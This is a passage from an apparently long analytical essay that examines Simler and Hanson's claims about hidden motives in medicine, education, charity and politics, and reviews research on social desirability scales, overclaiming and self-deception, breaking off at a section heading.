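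They argue that people conceal their motives because humans enforce rules about motives as well as actions. Hitting someone on purpose is judged worse than hitting them by accident, so people need a respectable account of why they acted, and they are less likely to give away a motive they don't know they have. Hanson allows that awareness varies. People are franker in a bar than in a job application, and atheists find it easier than believers to think churchgoers have hidden motives.

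An unflattering motive may explain behaviour that the usual story explains badly, but ignorance or habit may explain it even better. Even if the unflattering motive is the best explanation, Simler and Hanson still have to show that people are unaware of it.

### How signalling works

Most of the hidden motives in the book are motives to signal, which means spending money, time or effort to show others a quality they can't see directly. The economist Michael Spence published the standard model of signaling in 1973, using schooling as his example.

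Suppose the manager is hiring strangers and can't tell which are able. An able worker is worth 2 to the company and a less able one is worth 1. School teaches nothing useful, but less able people find it harder, so an amount *y* of schooling costs them *y* and able people only *y*/2. The manager pays 2 to anyone with a required amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

A less able applicant who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − *y*, so she will skip school if *y* is more than 1. An able applicant ends up with 2 − *y*/2, so she will go to school if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. With a requirement of 1.5, they get the following:

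| Applicant | Meets the requirement | Skips school |
|---|---|---|
| Less able | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Able | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1 |

The manager's policy works, because everyone she pays 2 is worth 2. But the schooling is pure waste. If half the applicants are able and nobody goes to school, she can pay everyone the average of 1.5, which is better for both groups. But if only one able applicant skipped school, the manager would take her for one of the less able.

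The model does not require self-deception. The applicants could all tell the manager exactly why they went to school, and she would still have good reason to pay them more.

### Medicine as a show of concern

In *Showing that you care* (2008), Hanson applies signalling to medicine. He notes that people are more willing to give friends and relatives medical help than other kinds of help, that they want others to see them giving it, and that extra medicine seems to add little to health on average. He thinks this is because paying for someone's care shows that you are on their side. A son who takes his mother to a third specialist about her back shows his devotion whether or not the specialist can help her.

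Wiblin and Harris give the extreme example of Charles II of England, who fell ill in 1685. His physicians blistered his scalp, attached pigeon droppings to his feet and prodded him with a red-hot poker, and he died within the week. Hanson suspects that the physicians needed to make it obvious to the King and the public that they had done everything possible. But physicians who simply believed in these remedies would have done much the same.

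De Barra, Cownden and Jansson offer a rival signalling explanation. Sick people depend on others, which tempts some people to feign illness. In their model, accepting unpleasant treatment, such as being burned with a red-hot poker, shows that one's need is real, because few healthy people would endure it just to rest in bed. The patient sends the signal in this model, whereas in Hanson's theory the person providing the care does. Both theories fit the long history of painful and useless remedies.

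Simler and Hanson's main evidence concerns the health benefits of extra medical care. They accept that vaccines, emergency medicine and obstetrics save many lives, but ask whether, for example, $7,000 of medicine a year makes people healthier than $5,000 does. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, researchers randomly gave some people free care and made others pay part of the cost. According to Hanson's *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, the experiment covered 7,700 people for three to five years, and those who used 30 to 40 per cent more medicine were no healthier, except in blood pressure, one of about 30 outcomes. With that many, we would expect one or two to pass the usual test of significance by chance.

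In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for a limited number of places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans. The winners got more treatment, had less medical debt, were less often depressed and rated their health more highly. But researchers found no clear improvement in physical measures such as blood pressure. Hanson also points out that most of the rise in self-rated health came before people received any treatment.

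The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticised Hanson in April 2024 for believing that medicine doesn't work. Hanson replied that he meant only marginal medicine, the additional care people get when it is cheap or plentiful. In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander argued that the insurance experiments couldn't show that marginal medicine doesn't work either. The RAND researchers had measured several conditions, such as obesity, that doctors of the time had no good drugs for. In Oregon, more people took diabetes drugs, but the expected benefit was too small for the study to detect. Alexander compared this to testing whether guns are lethal by giving a thousand people vouchers to buy one. If there were three more murderers among them than in a control group, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant, even if only three extra people had fired at anyone.

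In Oregon, for example, only about 70 of some 9,000 new Medicaid enrollees died, according to a letter by the economists Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer, reprinted in The Bulwark's *One Big Deadly Bill*. If Medicaid really reduced deaths by a fifth, it would prevent about 15 deaths in 70. But two groups without Medicaid, each with 70 expected deaths, would differ by 15 or more about 20% of the time by chance.

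Alexander also asked Hanson how anyone could cut marginal medicine. If doctors can't tell good treatments from bad ones and the average treatment is worth its cost, people should keep them all. If the average treatment isn't worth its cost, they should doubt antibiotics too. If doctors can tell the difference, they should drop the bad treatments, as most doctors already believe. In *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Alexander reports that Hanson chose the last option and suggested recognising marginal treatments by asking, for example, whether small hospitals offer them and whether one would pay for them oneself. Alexander said he basically agreed, except about the insurance studies.

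### Does extra insurance save lives?

Newer studies are large enough to measure effects on deaths. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin (2021), in *Health Insurance and Mortality*, analysed an experiment on 4.5 million American taxpayers without health insurance. The tax authority sent letters about the penalty for being uninsured to 3.9 million of them, chosen at random. Over the next two years, the letters increased coverage by only about a week per person, but among people aged 45 to 64 they reduced the death rate by about 0.06 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death for every 1,650 people.

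Hanson objects that the evidence is much weaker for the other age ranges tested and that the implied effect is absurdly large. Goldin and colleagues' preferred estimate is that each extra month of insurance reduced mortality by about 10 per cent. If every month had the same effect, two full years of coverage would cut mortality to about a thirteenth of its level without insurance (0.899²⁴ ≈ 0.08).

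In a reply that Alexander published, Goldin says that his team chose the age range to maximize the chance of detecting an effect, and that nobody should expect later months of insurance to help as much as the first few. The two groups had similar death rates before the letters and diverged afterwards, while letters to people who already had insurance made no difference. Goldin regards the experiment as strong evidence that insurance saves lives but weak evidence about how many lives it saves. That seems right, although Hanson's point about the other age ranges is a reason for some caution.

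Wyse and Meyer (2025), in *Saved by Medicaid*, compared deaths among 37 million low-income adults in states that expanded Medicaid and states that didn't. Expansion increased enrolment by 12 percentage points and reduced mortality by 2.5 per cent. If the whole benefit went to the new enrollees, their risk of dying fell by about 21 per cent (2.5 divided by 12). Reason (2025) gives a wide range for the 2.5 per cent figure, from 0.40 to 4.52 per cent.

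City Journal also reports the criticism that Wyse and Meyer had said in advance that their main sample would include disabled people, and that including them made the result only borderline significant. They replied that disabled people already had public insurance, so the expansion couldn't have given it to them. This is a good reason to leave disabled people out, though it would have been more convincing if Wyse and Meyer had given it before seeing the data. Levy and Buchmueller (2025) review the wider literature and conclude that several research designs now provide credible evidence that insurance reduces mortality.

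These results narrow Hanson's thesis more than they refute it. Giving insurance to someone who has none is different from giving a well-insured lawyer another scan, which may still be useless. But waste doesn't show that anyone wants to look caring. Alexander lists ordinary causes of waste, including tests doctors order just in case, antibiotics they prescribe for viral illnesses to please patients, and treatments that nearly always fail but help a few people. Some apparent waste also has benefits that the experiments didn't measure, such as one less day of severe earache.

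The strongest ordinary explanation is that patients can't tell which care is valuable. *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, whose abstract Alexander quotes, found that when older Americans had to pay more for their prescriptions, those at highest risk of a heart attack cut back more than others on the drugs most likely to help them, such as statins. In a survey, only a third of 65-year-olds thought that stopping their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences. The patients who cut back risked their lives, and ignorance of the risk explains that more simply than a hidden motive does. A defender of Hanson could still say that they gave up these pills first because pills taken alone at home are a poor way to show concern.

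Another objection is that Americans spend far more on medicine than people elsewhere without obviously caring more about their relatives. Hanson replies that the thesis doesn't have to explain every variation in spending. That is fair, but we then need some other variation that the thesis does predict. One test would be to let patients choose between treatments and randomly vary whether their families learn which other treatments were available.

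### Learning and certificates

For education, Simler and Hanson rely on the economist Bryan Caplan, who estimates in *The Case Against Education* (2018) that signalling accounts for about 80 per cent of the financial return to schooling. Students forget most of what they learn and seldom use the rest at work, yet bartenders with degrees earn more than those without. Hanson adds that he used to sit in on classes at Stanford without registering and nobody minded, which would be odd if students were paying for knowledge.

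Caplan also points to diploma effects. Hanson says that the final years of high school and college each raise pay about three times as much as other years, although students don't learn more in them. If each of the first three years of college adds 5 per cent to someone's pay and the last adds 15 per cent, half the total return comes from the last year. Caplan thinks employers are paying for the intelligence, conscientiousness and conformity that finishing a degree demonstrates.

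But people who leave after three years may differ from those who finish in ways that employers can see directly. To avoid this problem, Damon Clark and Paco Martorell (2014) compared students in Florida and Texas who had barely passed a high-school exit exam with students who had barely failed. The two groups had nearly the same skills, but those who passed were much more likely to have a diploma. Clark and Martorell found little sign that the diploma itself increased earnings.

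This is strong evidence against a large reward for the diploma itself, at least for weaker high-school students. It is less of a problem for Caplan's broader theory, because a student who attended for four years and failed by one question has shown nearly as much persistence as one who passed, and employers may be able to recognise that persistence without the diploma.

Other methods give very different answers. Gaurab Aryal, Manudeep Bhuller and Fabian Lange (2022) used changes in Norway's compulsory schooling laws to estimate that signalling accounts for about 30 per cent of the return to schooling. The economist Nick Huntington-Klein argues in *Human Capital Versus Signaling Is Empirically Unresolvable* (2021) that such research can't determine the shares due to signalling and human capital. Both theories predict that schooling raises pay, and both are flexible enough to fit most other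 findings. The extra pay that comes with a diploma, for example, might mean that employers value completion, or that students learn something unusually useful from a final-year project. There may also be no single figure, because the shares probably differ between a Norwegian teenager's extra year at school and an American master's degree.

The puzzles about learning also have less cynical explanations. Schools change their curricula slowly, and nobody knows which pupils will need algebra. Most people who could study for free don't, because they need deadlines and exams. Hanson finds it suspicious that new students know a lot about their dormitory and meal plan but hardly anything about what graduates in their subject go on to do. But a student can inspect a dormitory in ten minutes, years before she finds out about her career.

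Education is probably the best example of signalling, but it gives little support to the idea that people hide their motives. Most American students readily say in surveys that they are going to college to get a better job. Caplan observes that they are pleased when a professor cancels a class, and they don't hide that either. They may not have thought about whether employers are paying for skills or for proof of persistence, but a student can be wrong about employers without being wrong about her own motives.

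### Giving where others can see

Simler and Hanson think people give to charity partly to show that they are generous and well off. If so, donors should care who is watching and have little interest in what their money achieves.

The usual evidence that people are indifferent to results is a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. But ignoring the number of birds would not have impressed anyone, and the payments were hypothetical. People may have pictured one bird covered in oil and based their offers on how much that image upset them.

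There is better evidence that real observers affect giving. Erez Yoeli and colleagues (2013) invited Californians to help prevent blackouts by letting the power company turn down their air conditioning when demand was high. The sign-up sheets hung in shared areas of their buildings. About three times as many people joined when they had to write their name and flat number as when they wrote only an anonymous code.

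People seem to care about neighbours who can read their names, but pictures of eyes don't seem to make them more generous. In 2006 Melissa Bateson and colleagues put a picture above an honesty box for coffee and tea in a university department, alternating between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. This seemed to suggest that concern for reputation is so automatic that a photocopy can trigger it in people who know they are alone. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) combined the results of more than 20 experiments, they found that such images didn't make people give more or make them more likely to give. Keith Dear and colleagues (2019) did find an effect on antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft, which fell by about a third in their meta-analysis.

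Ignorance explains much of donors' indifference to results. Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary Americans thought the best charities for the world's poor were about one and a half times as effective as average ones, while experts put the figure at about a hundred times. Telling people about the difference led them to give more to the effective charities. Someone who buys a bad toaster soon finds out, but a donor usually never learns that her money did no good. This weakens the reply Hanson could make, that donors who cared about results would have looked them up.

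In his interview with Wiblin, Hanson says that knowing a charity is effective isn't enough to make someone give to it, because the people they want to impress also have to know. Researchers could test this prediction by telling donors, their friends or both about a charity's results. If telling only the donors changes where they give, even when nobody else will hear about the gift, then ignorance of the results was a large part of the problem.

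Some donors also know more about their motives than Simler and Hanson suggest. When Salvation Army bell ringers asked shoppers for money outside a supermarket, many more gave, but many others avoided the door where the ringer stood. Those who avoided it seem to have foreseen that they would feel obliged to give or guilty if they refused.

### Votes, interests and allies

Most voters know little about policy, yet many have strong opinions about it. Their opinions on issues with no obvious connection also tend to go together, so someone's view of gun control is a good guide to her view of climate policy. Simler and Hanson suggest that voters resemble officials in a one-party state, who have to keep demonstrating their loyalty. On this view, adopting all of a party's opinions, including the implausible ones, shows other members that a voter can be trusted.

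The usual explanation for voters' ignorance goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, who argued in 1957 that learning about politics isn't worth their time. Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Voting correctly is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. So it makes sense for her to follow a party that has agreed with her in the past, which also explains why she holds the party's whole set of opinions. Downs's argument doesn't explain as well why she votes at all or loses her temper when arguing about politics.

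An audience affects whether people vote. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter listing which of their neighbours had voted in earlier elections and promising an updated list afterwards. Turnout was 37.8 per cent in these households and 29.7 per cent in those that received no letter. But the ballot is secret, so a voter who wants to show loyalty can vote for the other side and lie about it. Loyalty signalling should therefore explain what people say about politics better than how they vote.

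People give different answers when they are paid for accuracy, which suggests that they don't believe everything they say. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with politically awkward answers, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. This fits loyalty signalling well but counts against the partisan answers being sincere, since many of these people could evidently give a less partisan answer when they had a reason to.

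In *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014), Jason Weeden and Kurzban argue that political opinions mostly follow self-interest. Poorer people tend to favour redistribution, for example, and people who marry early and have large families tend to favour rules that discourage casual sex. Many political scientists had concluded that self-interest matters little, which Weeden and Kurzban attribute partly to how those researchers analysed their data. If a woman's interests lead her to join a party, comparing her only with others in the same party removes much of the effect of those interests.

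Weeden and Kurzban define interests broadly enough to include social status and family life, which makes their theory more plausible but harder to refute. The theory also has trouble explaining opinions about distant matters. A retired teacher in Ohio may have a firm opinion about a foreign war even though she has little to gain from any particular policy on it.

In *Strange Bedfellows* (2023), David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton propose that political opinions come from alliances. People support groups that resemble them, depend on them, or share their friends and enemies, and then defend these allies with whatever arguments suit the occasion. They excuse their allies' wrongs, dwell on their allies' grievances, and blame their allies' failures on bad luck but their rivals' failures on laziness. They may appeal to freedom in one dispute and to authority in the next. On this view,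 a party holds its particular set of opinions because of the groups it has brought together, and a different history would have produced a different set.

The three theories should predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If the teacher starts a business and turns against business taxes while her party still supports them, self-interest is the better explanation. If her party gains the support of a group she used to criticise, and she starts making excuses for that group even in private, that is evidence for alliance theory. If she makes those excuses only when other party members can hear, she is probably signalling loyalty.

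Political psychology also provides unusually direct evidence of hidden causes. In 2003 Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a description of a generous or a strict welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. The students largely followed their own party, and liberals supported even a strict policy if Democrats did. Yet they said the details of the policy had mattered most and the party's position had mattered little. They were wrong about what had influenced them. But trusting a party isn't obviously an ugly motive, and they may have denied it to seem independent.

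### From rewarded signals to concealed motives

In Minds Almost Meeting's *Hidden Motives*, Hanson says he and Simler are mainly concerned with "distal" motives, such as the genetic and cultural evolution that shaped people's behaviour. This is an unusual sense of "motive". Suppose a woman sits up all night with her sick brother because she is worried about him. Such worry may have evolved partly because devoted relatives made attractive allies. But if she says she stayed because she was worried, she is right. She isn't confabulating by leaving out the evolutionary cause, just as someone who says he ate a cake because he likes sugar isn't confabulating by leaving out his ancestors' need for calories.

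Institutions can also reward signals that nobody intends to send. The manager in Spence's model pays the same wage to an applicant who studied Latin for love of the subject as to one who wanted to impress employers. If employers keep paying graduates more, colleges will stay full, whatever their students' motives. In *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson quotes a reviewer who similarly objects that the book provides evidence for the components of self-deception, such as modularity and bias, but rarely for self-deception itself.

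To find a concealed motive, researchers would have to study both people's behaviour and the same people's explanations for it. Yoeli's team, for example, could have asked residents why they joined the blackout scheme. If those who signed the public sheet denied that their neighbours influenced them, and were no better than outsiders at estimating the sheet's effect, that would show a hidden influence. The influence still might not be a motive, because people can respond to an audience out of habit.

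People should also change their methods when something else would serve their motive better. Suppose the son's relatives come to think that dragging his mother to specialists is selfish, though neither he nor they have learned anything new about her back. He should then lose interest in the third specialist if he secretly wants to look devoted, but he will probably keep the appointment if he is worried or badly informed.

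## Can questionnaires tell sincere self-flattery from deliberate image management?

Suppose a questionnaire had asked residents why they joined Yoeli's blackout scheme, and one wrote that she didn't care what her neighbours thought. She might believe this, or she might just want the researchers to think well of her. Psychologists call the tendency to give overly favourable answers about oneself "socially desirable responding". Since the 1950s they have written scales to detect it, mostly to correct people's answers to other questions, such as how often they take drugs or steal from work.

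Most of these scales describe conduct so virtuous that hardly anyone could truthfully claim it. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) gives as examples never gossiping and obeying the law even when there is little chance of getting caught. Someone who claims a long list of such virtues is probably exaggerating, but may not realize it.

### Self-deception and other-deception

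In 1978 Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur wrote separate questionnaires for sincere self-flattery and deliberate image management. Their Self-Deception Questionnaire asks about thoughts that they considered universal but upsetting, such as having hated one's parents. They assumed that someone who firmly denies all such thoughts is deceiving herself. Their Other-Deception Questionnaire asks about acts such as lying, which people almost certainly know they have done. In *Self-deception* (1979), Gur and Sackeim also looked for self-deception in people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voices.

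The questionnaires depend on assumptions about what everyone thinks and does. A woman who has never hated her parents gets the same score for saying so as a woman who has but can't admit it.

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus turned this distinction into the standard model in the field. For *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), he gave undergraduates several existing scales and used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of measures whose scores rise and fall together. The scales formed two main groups, which he interpreted as self-deception and impression management. A rival model that separated claiming good qualities from denying bad ones fitted the data less well.

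Paulhus then compared answers that students gave anonymously with answers they gave in public. If impression management is meant for an audience, it should increase when there is one, whereas people who believe their flattering answers should give them either way. Scores rose the most in public on the scales most closely associated with impression management. He recommended that researchers correct personality questionnaires for impression management but not for self-deception, presumably because an inflated view of oneself is part of one's personality.

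This is good evidence that the two groups of scales differ, but it doesn't show that they differ in sincerity. Kurzban and Aktipis think the mechanisms that store a person's sincere claims about herself are sensitive to her audience, so on their account sincere answers could also become more flattering in public. The same difficulty arises in dissonance experiments that use a sham lie detector. Conversely, a habitual liar might exaggerate as much on an anonymous form as in public.

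### The Balanced Inventory

Paulhus developed the model into the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. Its self-deceptive enhancement scale measures inflated confidence, with statements that one never regrets a decision, is completely rational, or is always right in one's first impressions of people. Paulhus and Vazire explain in *The Self-Report Method* that the item about first impressions is meant to find people who credit themselves with desirable but very unlikely qualities, rather than good judges of character. The impression management scale covers everyday conduct, with statements about never swearing, never taking other people's belongings and never criticising a friend behind his back.

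Each scale has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true). Half the statements are admissions, such as sometimes lying. The researcher reverses the ratings for these, then gives one point for every 6 or 7, so the score on each scale runs from 0 to 20.

Counting only extreme answers can change who seems to exaggerate more. Suppose that, after the reversals, Anna has a 5 for all 20 statements and her husband has a 7 for eight of them and a 1 for the other 12. Anna scores 0 and he scores 8 if the researcher counts only extreme answers, but she scores 100 and he scores 68 if the researcher adds up the ratings. Paulhus's method assumes that only extreme claims are implausible enough to count as exaggeration. Joachim Stöber, Dorothea Dette and Jochen Musch found in 2002 that adding up the full ratings gave more reliable scores, which also changed more consistently when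 they told people to make a good or bad impression.

According to the University of British Columbia's *The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*, practising clinicians and consulting companies must buy a commercial version of the inventory, which its publisher also calls the Paulhus Deception Scales. The name suggests that the scales can identify deception, which is the main point in dispute.

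### Saints and superheroes

In 1998 Paulhus and Oliver John divided desirable responding by content. People with an egoistic bias exaggerate their competence, courage or intelligence, while people with a moralistic bias exaggerate their honesty, kindness and self-restraint. In 2002 Paulhus combined this division with the older one, which gave four kinds of response.

| Content | The person believes it | The person says it for effect |
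|---|---|---|
| Egoistic (superhero) | Self-deceptive enhancement | Agency management |
| Moralistic (saint) | Self-deceptive denial | Communion management |

The division exposes a problem with the two original scales, which differ in content as well as in supposed sincerity. The enhancement scale is mostly about good judgment and self-confidence, while the impression management scale is mostly about good behaviour. If the manager who promoted her friend sincerely believes she is never unfair, she will tend to score high on impression management and look like a liar. An applicant who knowingly overstates his decisiveness will tend to score high on self-deceptive enhancement and look sincere.

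The manager's sincere but inflated view of her fairness belongs under self-deceptive denial. Paulhus wrote another 20 statements to measure this, including claims never to have envied anyone's good fortune or done anything shameful, but he warns that they are less well researched than the rest of the inventory. Scores from students at the University of British Columbia also raise doubts about them. Among students who answered honestly, men averaged 4.9 and women 6.9. Among those told to play up their good points, men averaged 8.5 and women 7.9. The increase was about one standard deviation for men and a quarter of one for women. People can evidently raise their scores deliberately, so a high score alone can't show that someone believes her answers.

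### Claiming to know what doesn't exist

Researchers usually can't check whether someone has ever envied a colleague, but they know that a claim to recognize an invented term must be false. In 2003 Paulhus and colleagues published an overclaiming questionnaire that asks people how familiar they are with various names and terms. About a fifth of these are invented, including the scientific terms "cholarine" and "plates of parallax".

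Suppose a man claims to know 80 per cent of the real items and 40 per cent of the invented ones. To separate his knowledge from his willingness to claim it, researchers use signal detection theory. They convert each percentage into a *z*-score, which is the point on a standard normal curve that has that percentage of the curve below it. The *z*-score for 80 per cent is 0.842 and for 40 per cent it is −0.253. His ability to tell real items from invented ones, called *d*′, is the difference between them:

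*d*′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) ≈ 1.10.

His bias, called *c*, is the average of the two scores with the sign reversed:

*c* = −(0.842 − 0.253)/2 ≈ −0.29.

A *d*′ of 0 would mean he couldn't tell real items from invented ones at all. A negative *c* means he tends to say yes, and a positive one means he tends to say no. If another man claims to know 60 per cent of the real items and 20 per cent of the invented ones, his *d*′ is also 1.10, but his *c* is +0.29. The two men are equally good at telling the items apart, but the first says yes more readily.

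It is less clear why he does so. *What does overclaiming represent?* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) lists four proposed explanations: unconscious self-enhancement, deliberate impression management, carelessness and real knowledge of the subject. A chemist might confuse "cholarine" with choline or chlorine because she knows more chemistry than most people. Some studies have linked overclaiming to narcissism and impression management, while others have found little or no connection. In 2019 Sascha Müller and Morten Moshagen found that overclaiming did not capture self-serving distortion, and suggested that it might come from automatic processes with no self-presentational purpose. If so, overclaiming resembles the mistakes of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers more than the work of a press secretary.

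Bensch, Paulhus and colleagues (2019) found in *Teasing Apart Overclaiming, Overconfidence, and Socially Desirable Responding* that overclaiming is distinct from other measures of positive bias, so it may add something to the older scales. But claiming to know chemistry is egoistic, and someone who pretends to recognise "cholarine" may still judge their own honesty accurately.

Researchers could write a moral version that asks people whether they have ever given money to a charity that doesn't exist. Every yes would be false, but researchers would still have to find out whether the person was lying or had confused the charity with a real one.

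### Are high scorers fakers or honest people?

In 2017 Gilad Feldman and colleagues reported that people who swear more are more honest. Part of their evidence was that people who swore more scored lower on a "Lie scale", which includes questions such as whether one has ever cheated at a game. Feldman's team assumed that high scorers were lying about their virtues. De Vries, Hilbig and colleagues (2018) replied that high scorers tend to be more honest than others, which would reverse the conclusion. If they are right, the people who said they had never cheated at a game were often telling the truth.

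Their reply draws partly on reports from acquaintances. In *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales* (2014), De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig studied 1,106 students and people who knew them well, such as friends, relatives and partners. The students' own answers on the impression management scale tended to agree with these people's descriptions of them. The scores were also related to Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. In *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style in Social Desirability Scales* (2016), Connelly and Chang combined many self-ratings and ratings by others. According to Lanz and colleagues, Connelly and Chang found that the scales reflect some exaggeration, but less than they reflect real personality traits.

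Friends are imperfect judges because they like the person and may exaggerate too. They also mostly see how she behaves in company, where impression management may matter most. Uziel (2014), in *Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception*, argues that people who score high on these scales are good at controlling themselves around others. In a later study, participants reported on their self-control three times a day for ten days, and high scorers reported more of it in company than when alone. If that is right, friends may accurately confirm a woman's good behaviour without knowing how she behaves alone. On the press-secretary account, successful self-presentation should also lead friends to describe her much as she describes herself.

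Anonymous tests of honesty largely avoid this objection. In *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015), Zettler, Hilbig and colleagues let people earn money by cheating in a task where nobody could identify the cheats. People with low impression management scores cheated more. If the scale measured a general willingness to deceive, we would expect high scorers to cheat more.

In another 2019 study, Müller and Moshagen had participants play a dictator game twice, once with imaginary money and once with real money. People with higher impression management scores showed a larger gap between their hypothetical and real generosity, but they were also less dishonest in a cheating task. Lanz and colleagues take the gap as a probable sign of socially desirable responding. However, the exaggeration doesn't have to be deliberate, because someone may sincerely expect to give away half of the money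 and then find that they want to keep it.

### What the meta-analysis shows

Lanz and colleagues combined 41 samples, with 8,980 participants, to see whether people who score highly on desirability scales are more generous or cooperative in economic games. They argued that the correlation should be negative if the scales measure exaggeration and positive if they measure real virtue. It was 0.04, so the scores account for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In the six samples with separate scores for Paulhus's two scales, the correlation was 0.07 for impression management and 0.03 for self-deceptive enhancement.

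The correlation was 0.07 in games with imaginary money and 0.02 in games with real money. This somewhat supports the idea that high scorers exaggerate, because generosity costs nothing in an imaginary game. But the correlation did not clearly differ between people who took part online, where they are more anonymous, and people who took part in person. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales probably measure a mixture of exaggeration and virtue, and recommend that researchers stop using them.

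The recommendation seems right, but the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for a mixture than they suggest. Suppose a scale measured only exaggeration, and generous people exaggerated as often as selfish ones. Its scores would not correlate with generosity, even though the scale worked as intended. A negative correlation would appear only if exaggerators were less generous, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. The correlation could also be low because sharing a few dollars with a stranger is very different from obeying traffic laws or keeping a friend's secret.

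Older evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that high scorers aren't simply hiding things. *Inverse relationship between defensiveness and lifetime prevalence of psychiatric disorder* describes a study of 380 people who filled in the Marlowe–Crowne scale, a widely used desirability scale from 1960. High scorers were less likely to have had a psychiatric disorder, judging by interviews with them and reports from their relatives. The relatives' reports make it harder to attribute the result to high scorers hiding their symptoms, although relatives sometimes hide them too.

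In the newest study, *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, Perinelli (2026) analysed six years of answers from 2,648 people in a Dutch survey. People who scored higher than others on social desirability in one year tended to do so in later years, and scores rose on average. How much a person's score changed was also related to her job satisfaction. Perinelli concludes that social desirability behaves like a personality trait. That may be so, but a lifelong habit of exaggerating would also be stable, and someone who exaggerates her honesty might also exaggerate how much she likes her job.

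Perinelli also discusses two scales that Alexander and colleagues introduced in 2025. One measures a lasting concern with what other people think. On the other, respondents report how they answered the survey they are taking, for example whether they made sure their answers met others' expectations. The second scale may identify people who knowingly adjusted their answers and don't mind admitting it. A sincere self-flatterer would truthfully deny doing so.

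### What an outside criterion would need

None of these measures can identify a person whose moral self-image is sincere but inaccurate. The scales record what she claims, but not whether she believes it or whether it is true. To find out, researchers need an independent record of her conduct and a way to get her to say what she really thinks of it.

Several techniques for getting franker answers don't help with the first requirement. In the randomised response technique, for example, each respondent privately flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose the question is whether they have ever stolen from work, and 65 per cent say yes. About 50 per cent said yes because they got heads. The other 15 per cent came from the half who got tails, so about 30 per cent of people have stolen. Nobody has to confess, because the researcher can't tell why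 any particular person said yes. But a woman who has persuaded herself that the office laptop was a gift will say no when the coin lands tails, just as she would in an ordinary interview.

Comparing people's views of themselves with their reputations doesn't settle the matter either. PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions* reports that people's opinions of themselves overlapped very little with their acquaintances' opinions of them. People who considered themselves moral, and whose acquaintances agreed, tended to contribute more to a common fund in an economic game. But when the two opinions differ, we can't assume that the acquaintances are right, because people may do good things that their acquaintances never hear about.

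Some evidence suggests that people, as a group, judge their own morality inaccurately. In 2014 Constantine Sedikides and colleagues reported that prisoners in England, many of them convicted of violence or theft, considered themselves more moral, kind and honest than the average member of the public, but only about as law-abiding. In 2000 Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared people's moral expectations more directly with their own behaviour. They asked students whether they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale, and 83 per cent said they would, though they expected only 56 per cent of other students to do so. Only 43 per cent bought one. Most of the wrong predictions were therefore too optimistic about the student's own generosity, but some students may have said yes because it was the nice thing to say.

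A moral self-image can also be accurate in one way and misleading in another. The Psychologist reports an experiment in which people could split $10 equally with someone else or keep $8. Those who said being moral was important to them were more likely to split the money equally. But among people judging the selfish choice, those with high moral identity scores were more lenient about their own decision than about other people's, especially if they also cared a lot about their reputation. Someone who looked only at how they divided the money would find support for their opinion of themselves and miss the double standard in their judgments.

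Batson's coin task could provide both the record and the sincere opinion. Participants would flip a coin many times to decide whether they or someone else gets a pleasant task, while a hidden camera records the results, as in Defever's experiment. Participants who lost 20 flips, for example, would later tell the others how often they accepted those losses. They would then answer the same question in private for a payment that depends on accuracy.

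| Person | Public answer | Private answer, paid for accuracy | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Image manager | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sincere self-flatterer | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Sincere self-flatterers and deliberate image managers give the same public answers. When a false answer costs them money, image managers change theirs, much as Democrats and Republicans gave less partisan answers when John Bullock's team paid them to be right. Self-flatterers keep their answers because they believe them, and so lose the payment.

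The payment would have to outweigh the embarrassment of admitting to 12, even in private. Researchers would also have to rule out forgetting. *Self-deception and failure to modulate responses* (2003) describes self-deception as ignoring signs of error instead of exploring what they mean. This suggests letting participants watch some of their losing flips on video and then asking the paid question again. Someone who had merely forgotten should revise her answer towards 12, and her first answer could as easily have been too low as too high. If she watches herself overrule the coin three times and still bets on 19, she has either a motive for believing it or a very poor grasp of the evidence. To tell which, the researchers could have her watch a stranger's flips and bet on those too.

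## Does self-deception require a divided mind?

A woman who watches a video of herself going against the result of a coin flip, and still bets money that she followed it, seems to be deceiving herself. The term suggests that she has lied to herself, which is hard to make sense of. A liar normally knows the truth and intends to hide it from the victim. If the woman is both liar and victim, she must both know and not know what she did.

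### The two paradoxes

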